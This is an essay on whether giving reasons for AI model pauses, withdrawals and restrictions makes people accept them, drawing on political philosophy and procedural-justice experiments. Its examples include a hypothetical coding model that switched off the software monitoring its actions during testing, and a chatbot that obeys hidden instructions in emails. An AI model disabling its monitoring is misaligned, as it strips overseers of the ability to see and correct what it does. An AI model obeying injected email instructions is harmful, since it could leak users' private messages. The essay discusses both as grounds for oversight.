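# Does explaining an AI pause, withdrawal or restriction make people accept it?

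## What counts as an intervention, an explanation and legitimacy

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the governments that oversee them, sometimes pause a model's training, keep it off the market, withdraw it from people who already use it, or restrict what it will do. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that weakened its answers to some requests about building AI systems, without showing users that it had done so. Three days after the release, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off foreign nationals' access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

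In both cases people objected to the silence as well as to the decision. It is harder to tell whether honestly explaining the reasons would have made either decision easier to accept, obey and keep in force, and answering that requires fairly precise definitions.

### Kinds of intervention

An intervention is a decision by a developer or a public authority to pause, withhold, withdraw or restrict an AI model or one of its features.

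A pause is a temporary halt to training, testing or release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward. The company paused this training on the latest models it meant to release while it tightened the security and monitoring of its research systems.

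Withholding keeps a finished model from the public. Staged release makes a model available in steps, to small or vetted groups first. The two overlap, because a model can be released to some people while it is withheld from everyone else. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied Fable 5, also covers Mythos 5, a version of the same model with some safeguards lifted, which Anthropic released only to vetted partners defending important software.

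Withdrawal removes a model or feature that people already use. In *Deployment corrections*, a guide to what developers can do when a released model turns out to be dangerous, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe how Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days. Neither model had been out long enough for other products to depend on it. O'Brien and his co-authors worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model once other products depend on it.

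Withdrawing an AI system is the equivalent of recalling a physical product, but the EU's AI Act uses the two words differently. Under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a "recall" includes disabling a system that organisations already have, while a "withdrawal" stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Switching off a chatbot that businesses already use is therefore a withdrawal in ordinary speech but a recall in EU law.

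A capability restriction leaves the model available but limits what it will do for some users or requests. O'Brien and colleagues list several ways to do this, including blocking particular users, capping the number of requests per hour, filtering out dangerous answers, reducing how much text the model can process at once and forbidding high-stakes uses. A developer can keep a restriction secret, but not a withdrawal, because people notice when a model disappears but may well not notice when it becomes slightly worse at one kind of task.

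Nearly all of these tools require the developer to keep the model on computers it controls. O'Brien and colleagues consider such restrictions largely unenforceable once anyone can download a model and run it at home. Whether the restrictions work then depends on whether people are willing to follow them.

### The layers of an explanation

An explanation can have four parts, and a decision-maker can give some without the others. Notice is a statement that an intervention has happened, but not why. Reasons are the stated grounds for it. Supporting evidence is anything that lets an outsider check those grounds, such as test results or incident reports. The ending condition is what would have to change for the intervention to stop.

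Suppose a company runs a chatbot that can read and answer its customers' email, and one night it switches that feature off.

| Layer | What the company would write to its customers |
|---|---|
| Notice | "We switched off email replies at 2 a.m. on Tuesday. Everything else works as before." |
| Reasons | "A stranger can hide instructions in an email, and the chatbot may follow them. It could forward your private messages." |
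| Supporting evidence | "We sent the chatbot 200 test emails with hidden instructions, and it obeyed 18 of them. Our method and results are attached, along with those of a security firm that repeated the test." |
| Ending condition | "We will switch the feature back on when the chatbot obeys none of 200 new test emails from the same firm." |

Customers who get only the notice know to answer their own mail. Those who also get the reasons can judge whether the danger concerns them, and can argue back. But they still have to take the company's word for it, and some will guess that the company turned the feature off because it cost too much to run. This is motive suspicion, the belief that a stated reason hides another one, such as publicity, cost or politics. More reasons from the same company do little to reduce it, because these customers already doubt the company's reasons. They can check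 test results, however, and later they can check whether the company keeps to its ending condition. If the chatbot passes the test and the feature stays off, the company left something out of its explanation.

OpenAI's announcement was less specific on the last point. The company wrote that its largest planned training run would stay on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" (evidence that the model behaves as its makers intend). It gave no test score or date, so an outsider could not have told when the condition was met.

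European law already requires something close to these layers for content moderation. Under the Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's content must send a "statement of reasons" to any user whose content it removes or restricts. The statement covers the type of restriction, the grounds, and the facts and circumstances behind the decision, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the public database of these statements. The law's text, as given in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also requires the statement to include where the measure applies and how long it lasts, if relevant. The public database offers less supporting evidence because it does not contain the post or video in question, so readers can see the platform's stated reasons but can't check whether the decision was right.

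Explaining a decision is also different from making it in the open. *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, an experimental study of decisions in schools, tests both. It calls giving careful reasons after a closed-door decision "transparency in rationale", and letting people watch the whole process "fishbowl transparency". The email company offers only transparency in rationale, because nobody outside saw its staff argue about whether 18 failures in 200 were too many.

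Who receives each layer of an explanation, and when, can matter as much as the wording. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer emails its ordinary customers, contacts safety-critical ones separately to discuss substitute systems, and informs government agencies and industry partners. The European Commission also separates information by audience. The statement to an affected user can include ways to appeal, which the public database leaves out because they concern only that user.

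A decision-maker can explain an intervention beforehand, when it happens, or afterwards. OpenAI wrote about its two-week pause in the past tense, while its largest run was still on hold. A general notice may also not reach users at the moment an intervention affects them. Anthropic disclosed the hidden Fable 5 restriction in its 319-page system card, in a passage quoted in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. A user whose answer the safeguard had just weakened would have had to find that passage and then guess whether it applied to their answer.

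*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The 18 emails that fooled the chatbot are an example, because they would be as useful to a thief as to an auditor. Instead of publishing them, the company could show them to a vetted reviewer, an outsider who is allowed to see confidential evidence and report a judgement on it.

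### Perceived and normative legitimacy

"Legitimacy" has two meanings, and arguments about AI policy often confuse them. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish them in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, an essay on bodies such as the World Trade Organization. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, and sociological legitimacy, or perceived legitimacy, if people widely believe it has that right. For a single decision, perceived legitimacy is the belief that the decision-maker had the right to decide and decided properly.

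Surveys and experiments can measure only people's belief in legitimacy, but that belief is still worth measuring. The sociologist Max Weber held that faith in a social order makes it more stable than self-interest or habit can, according to the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010).

Perceived and normative legitimacy can each exist without the other. If a popular minister orders a chatbot offline and the public approves, the order has perceived legitimacy. But it has no normative legitimacy if no law gives the minister that power and nobody at the ministry has tested the chatbot. The reverse can happen when a regulator bans a chatbot under a clear and fairly made law, after testing it and hearing the company's side, and allows an appeal. If most users believe a false rumour that a competitor paid for the ban, it has normative legitimacy but little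 perceived legitimacy.

The law in that example is only part of what gives the regulator its right. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that a global institution is legitimate merely because states set it up lawfully. Other theorists doubt that people's belief in an authority's right can be separated so cleanly from the right itself. David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that power is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people under it. If he is right, people need published reasons to compare a decision with their own standards, so publishing them does more than improve the decision-maker's image.

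These theories are about states and international bodies. A developer that switches off its own product does not rule anybody in quite that sense, so the question is narrower: whether the company was entitled to do this to its customers, and whether it did so properly. Contracts help establish that entitlement. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write the power to restrict a model into their customer agreements. A customer who has signed such an agreement then has what Buchanan and Keohane call a content-independent reason to comply, just as a club member who agreed to follow the club's rules is bound even by rules that make little sense.

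Having legitimate reasons for an intervention is separate from carrying it out properly, and a company can do one without the other. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for its June restriction but still considered hiding it a serious mistake.

### Agreement, trust and obedience

Agreement is easy to mistake for legitimacy. A customer who never used the email feature will readily accept its removal (that is, be willing to go along with it), whether or not they think the company had the right to remove it. People who dislike a decision but accept it anyway are more informative. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005), in *Why do people accept public policies they oppose?*, looked for such people using an experiment in a representative US survey.

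There may not be many people who accept a decision they dislike. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) argue in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* that acceptance depends mostly on outcome favourability, or how far a decision gives people what they wanted. Any study that reports high acceptance of an explained decision therefore has to show that its participants did not simply like the result.

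Trust is an expectation about conduct, for instance that a company is competent or tells the truth. Someone can trust a developer's engineers completely and still think that a private firm should not decide alone who may use a powerful model. Legitimacy also has to be kept separate from the standards people use to judge it. *Legitimacy, trust and legal cynicism*, a review of research on the police, distinguishes the public's belief in an authority's right to rule from the criteria behind that belief. The same distinction is needed for AI, because if "legitimate" meant "open about its reasons", openness would raise legitimacy by definition and research could not test whether it does.

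Obedience is the weakest evidence that people consider a decision legitimate, because they also obey out of fear or convenience. Anthropic obeyed the June order while disagreeing with it, and maintained that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process. Software customers may not even have a choice about complying. When a company removes a feature from its own servers, all of them lose it immediately, even those who are angry about it.

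### Whether an intervention holds up

Four measures together show whether an intervention holds up.

1. People judge it fair. Surveys and experiments can ask them directly. Complaints are a rougher sign, since contented customers seldom write in.
2. People comply and do not circumvent it. Circumvention means getting round an intervention instead of complying with it. A customer of the email company might reconnect the mailbox through another firm's software and bring the danger straight back.
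3. It survives challenge, whether in court, in the press or inside the organisation that imposed it. Length of time is a poor guide here. A two-week pause that ends because its condition was met has held up, and a restriction that a developer meant to keep but drops after a day of protest has not.
4. The decision-maker keeps its credibility, so that people believe its next warning. Damage of this kind can take years to show. A company could do well on every other measure with a false reason and lose its credibility when the truth came out.

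Results on each measure will also vary with the audience. Users bear the loss, and many of them cannot assess the technical grounds. Experts can, but they will want more than a summary, and some are also users whose work a restriction interrupts. Rivals have a commercial interest in how an intervention looks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that after OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might require one. That may be true, but a competitor would be expected to say it either way. Governments may see evidence that nobody else does, and sometimes they are defending an order they issued themselves. Most of the public will never use the feature or read a system card, and will hear about the decision from a news report that gives only a one-sentence summary of the reasons.

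## Why giving reasons might, or might not, win acceptance

A developer might explain a pause because it owes people an explanation, or because it expects the explanation to make them more willing to accept the pause. These motives are distinct, since a company could owe its customers an explanation that changes nobody's mind, or win acceptance with one it didn't owe. Philosophers have mostly argued about what decision-makers owe people, and psychologists about what leads people to accept decisions.

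### The publicity principle

The usual starting point is Immanuel Kant, who held in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is "incompatible with publicity". One of his examples is a large state that wants to annex a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. If the large state announced its maxim, the small states would unite against it and the plan would fail. Kant took this need for secrecy as a sign of injustice.

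According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), the publicity test is hypothetical. A principle must be able to survive publication before an ideal, rational public, but nobody has to publish it. Passing the test doesn't make a principle right. The test also applies to the principle, not to every act under it. Police can keep the date of a raid on the mafia secret, because the general principle that police may surprise criminals would survive publication.

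This leaves a loophole, because someone has to decide how broadly to state the principle. "We weaken some answers without telling the user" would probably cause an outcry, while "We limit dangerous uses and do not always reveal how" probably would not. Both describe Anthropic's June restriction on Fable 5, and Kant gives no rule for choosing between them. The test is also weakest against the most powerful, since a state that no neighbour can resist could announce its plan and carry it out anyway.

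The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view. He thought that some acts are right only if they stay secret, because other people would copy them in the wrong circumstances, and that this doctrine should itself be kept fairly secret. His view has some force when sharing information could cause harm (an information hazard), though it sounds sinister.

The American political philosopher John Rawls also argued, in his doctrine of public reason, that people who exercise political power should justify it only with reasons they can reasonably expect all citizens to endorse. A minister who bans a chatbot because it mocks her religion fails this test, but if she bans it because it leaks medical records, she gives a reason that people of any faith could accept. Rawls wanted rules to be public as well, meaning that people can understand them and check whether they are followed.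 A promise to resume training "once the model is safe" is hard to understand and hard to check.

One argument for these demands is that meeting them makes institutions more stable. Citizens are more likely to support institutions they see as just, so institutions that can be publicly justified should last longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an "alleged psychological fact", and evidence could prove it wrong.

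Kant wrote about public law and Rawls about political power. Their arguments apply to a government order to suspend a model, but they don't obviously apply to a company that takes its own product off sale.

### When a private company owes an explanation

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, offers an argument that can reach companies. It has four steps.

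1. Power over other people, which they cannot exercise in return, is in tension with their liberty, their equal standing and their ability to govern themselves together.
2. Good results do not remove this tension. The powerful must also follow proper procedures and have the right to decide.
3. When the stakes are high and someone uses power to govern, the community that authorises this power must be able to find out whether it meets those conditions.
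4. The community cannot find out unless the powerful are able to explain their decisions.

Lazar illustrates the third step with a town that appoints 100 litter constables in secret and keeps no record of their names. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up a wrapper. The passer-by cannot tell whether the order is genuine, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any authority.

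For Lazar, governing means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. Companies do this too, for example when OpenAI decides which requests its model GPT-4 will refuse. A capability restriction therefore fits Lazar's argument quite easily, at least if many people depend on the model. A pause in training is harder to fit, because a company that stops training enforces no rule on anybody.

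The customer agreements that O'Brien and colleagues recommend would not satisfy Lazar, who doubts that people really consent to terms of service. Consent counts only if people have a reasonable alternative, and one customer cannot consent to burdens that fall on someone else. A company with an ordinary chatbot could reasonably reply that its customers have several rivals to choose from, but that reply is weak if its model is the only one that can do a particular job.

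Lazar argues that the powerful owe explanations first to the political community, rather than to each affected customer, and should pitch them at a reasonably competent citizen. They need to be able to explain a decision when asked, but they don't have to explain every one. If the details are sensitive, they can give them to elected representatives in a secure setting, as armed forces do. They must also explain who made the decision and how, as well as why it was right. "This model could help someone build a weapon" may show that a restriction was right, but it leaves out who imposed it and how they reached the decision.

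*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) instead starts from individuals' weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means putting their interests to decision-makers, planning around the rules and getting mistakes corrected. Its other premises are that opaque institutions threaten this interest, that explanations are necessary to protect it, and that decision-makers can provide them without too great a burden. People would have the resulting right only against hierarchical institutions, public or private, that they cannot avoid, and only when the stakes are high. It would apply to a government order that bars a whole group of people from using a model, but not to a company whose chatbot customers can easily replace, though it might if people came to need that company's model to earn a living.

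Vredenburgh also explains why evidence is no substitute for reasons. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs, and every employer turned him down after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people with the same evidence and no lawyer in the family would not have known what to make of it. If a developer published raw test results for a paused model without saying why they mattered, most of its customers would not know what to make of them either. Vredenburgh thinks even a good explanation achieves little if people have nowhere to appeal.

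Other philosophers are sceptical. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) doubts that anyone can extract the desired explanations from automated systems, and recommends judging such systems by their outcomes. The first problem matters less here, because people decide on a pause and can usually say what they considered. Judging by outcomes is a more serious alternative, but outsiders will struggle to measure the harm that a successful pause prevents. Lazar, replying to a similar objection about medicine, says that patients accept a drug nobody can explain because trials have shown that it works, and because they trust doctors, whose interests match their own. People affected by a decision about AI often have none of these assurances.

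### Procedural justice

These duties apply whether or not explanations persuade anyone. The psychologist Tom Tyler is interested in whether they do. In *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, Tyler (2006) holds that people who believe an authority is legitimate feel they ought to defer to it, and do so voluntarily. Tyler thinks this makes authorities more effective in times of scarcity, crisis and conflict, when they are likely to ask people to give something up.

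Punishment seems to be a weak alternative to giving reasons. The essay *Obeying the Law in America* cites a review of research on drug use that found people's estimates of the risk of arrest and punishment explained only about 5 percent of the variation in use. In a 2009 lecture, Tyler said that effective regulation of illegal music downloads is very difficult because so many people break the law. Restrictions on downloadable AI models are about as hard to enforce, so a developer has to rely on persuasion.

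Procedural justice is the idea that people judge how an authority reached a decision as well as what they got from it. Colquitt (2012), in *Organizational Justice*, traces it to research on courtrooms by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who argued in 1975 that people in a dispute consider a procedure fair when they can voice their concerns and so try to influence the result. Their argument favors listening to people, and a company can give excellent reasons for a pause without having listened to anyone. Procedural justice therefore supports explanations only indirectly, because reasons are some evidence that the company considered the right things and held everyone to the same standard.

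The timing of an explanation may also matter. *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice* (Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues, 2001) describes a theory that people seldom know whether they can trust an authority, so they judge by how fairly it treats them. According to the theory, they give extra weight to whatever they learn first. If a developer switches off a model and explains why only days later, many customers may already have made up their minds.

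### Three questions about a paused model

Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano's fairness theory holds that people assign blame for a setback by comparing what happened with what might have happened. They ask whether they would have been better off otherwise, whether the decision-maker could have acted differently, and whether it should have. They see an injustice only if the answer to all three questions is yes.

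Suppose a company has promised to release a new coding model on 1 March. On 25 February it pauses the release because, during a test, the model switched off the software that was recording its actions. The owner of a small firm has already promised a client work that depends on the new model.

At first she thinks she would have been better off if the model had arrived on time. The company gave a date, so she can easily picture that happening and the client paying. The explanation might change her mind, because a model that hides its actions could also have hidden mistakes in the client's software, and she would have had to answer for them.

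**Could the company have acted differently?** Unlike a company under a government order, it cannot say it had no choice, but it can describe the alternatives it tried. If it added stricter monitoring and the model switched that off too, releasing on time begins to look impossible. According to Cropanzano and colleagues, the decision-maker's own account strongly influences how people answer this question.

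**Should the company have acted differently?** This is a moral question, and the test results may not settle it. The owner could accept that the model was unsafe and still be angry if the company warned its largest customers a week before it warned her.

She feels wronged only if she answers yes to all three questions, so a good explanation needs to change only one answer. But an honest explanation can also give her a new complaint. If the company admits that its engineers first saw the problem in December and ignored it, she learns that it could have warned her two months earlier, which a notice without reasons would not have revealed.

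Fairness theory, which comes from workplace research, claims that people blame an authority more for a bad outcome when its procedure was unfair. *Procedural fairness, outcome favorability, and judgments of an authority's responsibility* (Brockner, Fishman and colleagues, 2007) found support for this claim in workplaces. How well this carries over to software is uncertain. An employee who resents the boss usually has to stay for a while, whereas the owner in this example can switch to a rival's model the same day.

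### A reason as a commitment

A reason is usually broader than the decision it supports. In *Thinking like a lawyer* (2009), an introduction to legal reasoning, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that a court that gives a reason for one ruling commits itself, at least provisionally, to ruling the same way in other cases the reason covers. Similarly, once the coding company has said that it paused a model for switching off its monitoring, people will expect it to pause the next model that does so, even in the week before an important launch.

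This mostly benefits customers, who can predict what the company will do and complain if it treats two similar models differently. It also makes dishonesty riskier. A company that invents a safety reason to cover a budget problem may later have to either pause a profitable model for the same reason or admit that the reason was made up.

A company that announces it paused a model for switching off its monitoring commits itself before it understands the problem. That model may have done so to avoid detection, while a second might do so by accident when freeing up disk space. The company would then want to treat them differently, and would have to explain why to people who remember its first announcement. A cautious lawyer will foresee this and suggest that the company say it is pausing "out of an abundance of caution", which commits it to almost nothing but gives customers almost no information.

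### Why reasons might fail or backfire

People who have lost a tool they need may not care why. Esaiasson and colleagues argue that acceptance depends mostly on outcomes, which would make explanations a minor matter. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, report a more mixed pattern, in which the fairness of an outcome matters more to people's satisfaction with the result, while the fairness of the procedure matters more to their opinion of the institution. If so, explaining a pause might protect a developer's reputation even if its customers still resent the pause. The explanation may not reduce circumvention much either, because even a fully convinced customer can open a rival's chatbot to meet a deadline.

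Brockner and colleagues say researchers commonly find that fair procedures make the most difference when outcomes are bad. People who are pleased with a decision have little reason to ask how it was made.

Publishing reasons also gives opponents something to attack. Suppose a company withholds a model because it "finds serious software flaws too easily", and researchers then show that an older public model finds the same flaws. The company may then be unable to defend its decision, even if it had other good grounds that it could not reveal. Saying less would have been safer for the company, and possibly for everyone else.

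Openness can also change how people make decisions. The political theorist Jon Elster, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that full publicity encourages grandstanding, and preferred a mixture of private committee discussion and public debate. According to the same entry, civil servants who know citizens can request their documents may start discussing awkward matters aloud instead of in writing. A developer that had to publish its debates about pauses might similarly leave its real disagreements out of the minutes and discuss them privately.

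Customers may also suspect the company's motives. Safety is a flattering reason for an AI company to give, because calling a model too dangerous to release also implies that it is very powerful, which investors like to hear. A customer who notices this may trust the company less after the explanation. Public reason has a similar weakness, which philosophers call the Insincerity Objection. A Christian who opposes abortion on religious grounds may offer a secular argument that she doesn't find persuasive, because other people will accept that kind of argument. A company that stops a model because it costs too much to run has the same incentive to cite safety instead. If customers believe the false reason, they may accept the decision as readily as they would for a true one, so their acceptance does not show that the explanation was honest.

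### What each view predicts

Experiments cannot refute the philosophical duties, apart from Rawls's claim about stability. The other views lead to predictions that sometimes conflict. For example, the people who lose most from a pause should respond strongly to reasons if procedural justice is right, and hardly at all if acceptance depends mainly on outcomes. To distinguish between these views, a study has to compare the same decision with and without reasons, and ask people separately about the decision and about whoever made it.

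| View | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stability argument | Interventions under published rules that people can check last longer than similar ones under secret rules. | Unexplained interventions last just as long. |
| Procedural justice | Reasons raise acceptance even among people who lose by the decision, and consulting them beforehand raises it further. | Reasons persuade only people who already liked the decision. |
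| Fairness as a shortcut | Reasons work better with the announcement than a week later. | The delay makes no difference. |
| Fairness theory | Reasons help when they show that the decision-maker had no better option, and hurt when they reveal an avoidable mistake. | All reasons help about equally, including admissions of fault. |
| Reasons as commitments | A decision-maker that breaks its own stated rule loses more credibility than one that never stated a rule. | People do not notice the inconsistency, or do not mind it. |
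| Outcomes dominate | Gains and losses predict acceptance. Reasons may improve opinions of the decision-maker but do not reduce circumvention. | People who lose heavily comply more when they know why. |
| Reasons as targets | Specific reasons attract more challenges, and more reversals, than vague reasons or none. | Decisions with specific reasons survive challenge more often. |
| Motive suspicion | People doubt reasons that suit the decision-maker, unless outsiders can check them. | People believe convenient reasons as readily as costly ones. |

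## Experiments on explained and unexplained decisions

Psychologists have often compared how people react to the same bad news when it comes with an explanation and when it doesn't, usually in workplaces. Political scientists later used the same method to study school rules, fines and court rulings, and found that explanations had weaker and less consistent effects.

### Employees who get bad news

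*To justify or excuse?* (2003), a meta-analysis by Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, pooled results from 54 independent samples and related explanations to people's judgements of fairness and to three kinds of response. Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005), in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, list these responses as cooperation, retaliation (such as theft, complaints and anger) and withdrawal (such as quitting or taking one's business elsewhere). The meta-analysis found strong effects on both judgements and responses, and explanations helped more when the outcome was bad. According to *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, a trade-press report on the meta-analysis by PLANSPONSOR, employees are about 43 percent less likely to retaliate after an unpleasant decision if they get an adequate explanation.

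An experimenter can randomly assign whether a manager gives an explanation, but whether that explanation is adequate is usually the employee's own opinion. Bobocel and Zdaniuk point out that researchers running workplace surveys typically ask employees whether management explained an event adequately. An employee who already likes her boss will probably say yes, and she probably wouldn't have retaliated anyway. Some of the link between adequate explanations and good behaviour may therefore reflect earlier goodwill, in which case writing a better memo would have a smaller effect than the headline figure suggests.

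A poor explanation can also do harm. In one experiment that Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe, observers who read an inadequate excuse for a diversity policy thought the policy less fair than observers who read no explanation. In another, Skarlicki, Folger and Gee gave people a bad outcome with a polite message or an apology that contained no real information. They felt more unfairly treated than people who received no message, and were more likely to think someone was trying to manipulate them. This is about as close as the workplace research comes to studying suspicion about motives. A developer that withdraws a feature and writes only "We're sorry for the inconvenience and value your patience" sends roughly the message that Skarlicki and his colleagues tested.

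Whether people believe an explanation also depends on what the explainer did long before. Rousseau and Tijoriwala surveyed nurses at a hospital that was reorganising their work. Nurses were more willing to accept management's account of the change if they had a good relationship with the hospital or if their coworkers accepted the account.

The evidence that prompt explanations work better than late ones is mixed. Conlon and Murray studied people who had written to companies to complain. Customers who were satisfied with the speed of the reply were also more satisfied with the explanation and more willing to buy from the company again. But the actual speed of the reply made no difference to their reactions. People who liked the answer may have remembered it as quick.

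### The pay cut

Nearly all of this research relies on what people say, but *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) measured behavior. After losing two large contracts, a manufacturer in the American Midwest decided to cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks at two of its plants instead of laying anyone off. Greenberg randomly chose which plant would get a thorough explanation.

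At that plant the company president met with the workers for about 90 minutes. He told them that he had considered every other possibility, that nobody would lose a job and that the cut applied to him too. He showed charts of how the lost contracts affected the company's cash flow, repeatedly said he was sorry, and answered questions for about an hour. At the other plant a vice president spoke for 15 minutes. He mentioned the lost contracts, offered to answer one or two questions and left to catch a plane. A third plant, which had not depended on the contracts, kept its normal pay and served as a comparison.

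Greenberg used the company's weekly figures for "shrinkage" to estimate theft. Shrinkage was the percentage of tools, supplies and other stock that had disappeared without a known cause such as waste, sales or ordinary use. The staff who took the inventory did not know what he expected to find.

| During the ten weeks | Full pay | Pay cut, thorough explanation | Pay cut, brief explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
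| Stock missing without known cause | 3.7% | 5.7% | 8.9% |
| Workers who resigned | None | 1 | 12 |

Theft was 5.2 percentage points higher at the plant given the brief explanation than at the plant on full pay, and 2.0 points higher at the plant given the thorough one. The increase was therefore about three fifths smaller with the thorough explanation. Theft fell back at both of these plants when normal pay returned.

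In the questionnaires, workers who had heard the thorough explanation rated their pay about as fair during the cut as before it, yet theft at their plant still rose. Anyone who had looked only at the questionnaires would have concluded that the explanation had solved the problem, and would have missed the drop in compliance.

Employees at both of Greenberg's plants learned why the cut was happening and how long it should last, so the study did not compare giving a reason with giving none. At one plant, employees also saw charts as supporting evidence, heard the president express regret in person, and had an hour of his attention. Any of these might explain the difference in results between the plants. Greenberg's later experiments separated detailed information from personal concern. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report that each helped, and that explanations worked best with both.

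Each condition also had only one plant. The figures might look the same if workers at the second plant had always been more tolerant of theft under pressure, or had trusted management less. Greenberg acknowledges this problem and notes that theft rates before the cut did not differ significantly between the plants, which makes a prior difference between the workers less likely but doesn't rule it out. The result is good evidence that a generous explanation can change behaviour, but weak evidence about how much. A software company with millions of users could send them all the charts, but could hardly give them each an hour with its president.

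### "We had no choice" and "it was right"

Researchers divide most explanations into two types. An excuse admits the result is bad but denies responsibility for it. A justification accepts responsibility but argues that the result is not as bad as it looks, often because it serves a higher goal. The president in Greenberg's study used both when he said that nothing else was feasible and that the cut would save everyone's job.

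*To justify or excuse?* found excuses more effective than justifications. In an interview that PLANSPONSOR summarised, lead author John Shaw gave a reason that follows from fairness theory. After a good excuse, people can't imagine a better alternative, so they have little to blame anyone for. A justification prompts them to judge for themselves whether the goal justified the decision, and they may decide that it didn't.

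A company that suspends a model on a government's orders can use those orders as an excuse. One that pauses a model voluntarily may be tempted to call the pause unavoidable, but excuses can harm the reputation of whoever makes them. Bobocel and colleagues asked participants to imagine that their manager had refused a request. When he blamed other people, participants found him friendlier and more likeable but a weaker leader than when he accepted responsibility or gave no explanation. Other psychologists warn that excuses can make a person look deceitful or ineffectual. A developer that wants people to believe its next warning would be wise to use an excuse only if it is true.

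The advantage of excuses may not extend to customers either. Conlon and Murray compared companies' replies to complaints and found that customers responded better to replies that accepted responsibility than to replies that denied it. Their explanation is that people who write a complaint have already decided whom to blame, so an excuse no longer helps. However, the evidence on apologies is inconsistent. In at least two other studies, an apology reduced people's sense of injustice less than a justification did.

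Employers and software companies therefore give their reasons to somewhat different audiences. A customer who has just discovered that a feature is missing may still be open to "we had no choice", but probably not after she has spent a day finding out why her product stopped working.

### School rules, traffic safety and fines

Experiments on public decisions mostly use vignettes, short descriptions of a realistic case that participants read before answering questions. *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* used a vignette about a decision on school rules. Participants who learned the reasoning behind the decision were more willing to accept how it was made, even if the decision-makers had met behind closed doors and gave their reasons only afterwards. Opening the whole debate increased this acceptance further only when the debate was respectful and rational.

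The subject of the decision seems to matter too. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, de Fine Licht (2014) gave 1,032 participants a decision about either culture and leisure or traffic safety. The experiment was based on the argument that openness helps less when a decision involves trade-offs about human life or well-being. Openness could increase acceptance, but the effect depended on the policy area. Giving only a justification could bring benefits while avoiding some of the risks of fuller openness. The dependence on policy area is slightly discouraging for AI developers, because a pause they justify by citing serious danger looks more like a decision about traffic safety than one about leisure.

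De Fine Licht's *Transparency actually* reports a separate experiment, with 1,099 participants, on whether people notice how open a decision really is. Those who believed the process was transparent considered it fairer and were more willing to accept the result. Their belief came largely from cues, such as statements by outsiders that the process was open, and the actual degree of openness had no direct effect on acceptance. If people judge AI companies in the same way, a newspaper's description of a company as secretive could outweigh a long, careful explanation from the company. A company could also gain acceptance by arranging for someone to call it open, which would improve its perceived legitimacy without improving its normative legitimacy.

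*Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, a Dutch study by Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, is the closest of these studies to a regulator's intervention. The researchers randomly assigned 1,546 people to read about the Dutch regulator of financial markets, education or health care. A control group read only a general description of the agency. Everyone else read that it had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a second chance, and then imposed a sanction after all. One group learned only that the agency had imposed the sanction, while the others also learned how it had reached that decision (the process), why (the rationale), or both. Participants then rated the agency's competence, good intentions and honesty on a nine-item scale.

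People who had read about the decisions trusted the agency more than the control group did, but the difference was small, with the experimental treatment accounting for about 2 percent of the variation in trust. The difference was statistically clear for the education and health care regulators but not for the financial one. Across all three regulators combined, trust did not differ detectably between people who read that the regulator had acted and people who read why.

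This result counts against the view that reasons matter more than notice, but the design may have hidden some of the effect of reasons. Participants who saw the sanction alone had already read why the agency earlier gave the organisation a second chance. Sanctions against rule-breakers are also popular. In the finance and health care cases, participants agreed more with the punishment than with the second chance, so there was little resistance for reasons to reduce.

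The exception was education, where the rationale alone raised trust more than the other kinds of information did. The sanction there was a heavy fine on a school, to be paid from its teaching budget, and participants considered this decision harder than the other two. Perhaps people want reasons more when a decision also hurts innocent people, as pausing a popular model does. But this is one positive result out of three. The comparison group also included people who had read the rationale together with the process, and it is hard to see why adding the process should cancel the benefit.

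The Dutch results are also hard to reconcile with de Fine Licht's idea about life and death. Openness raised trust in the health care regulator, which deals with safety, but had no clear effect on trust in the financial one. Both studies support the view that context matters, but they differ on which contexts favour openness.

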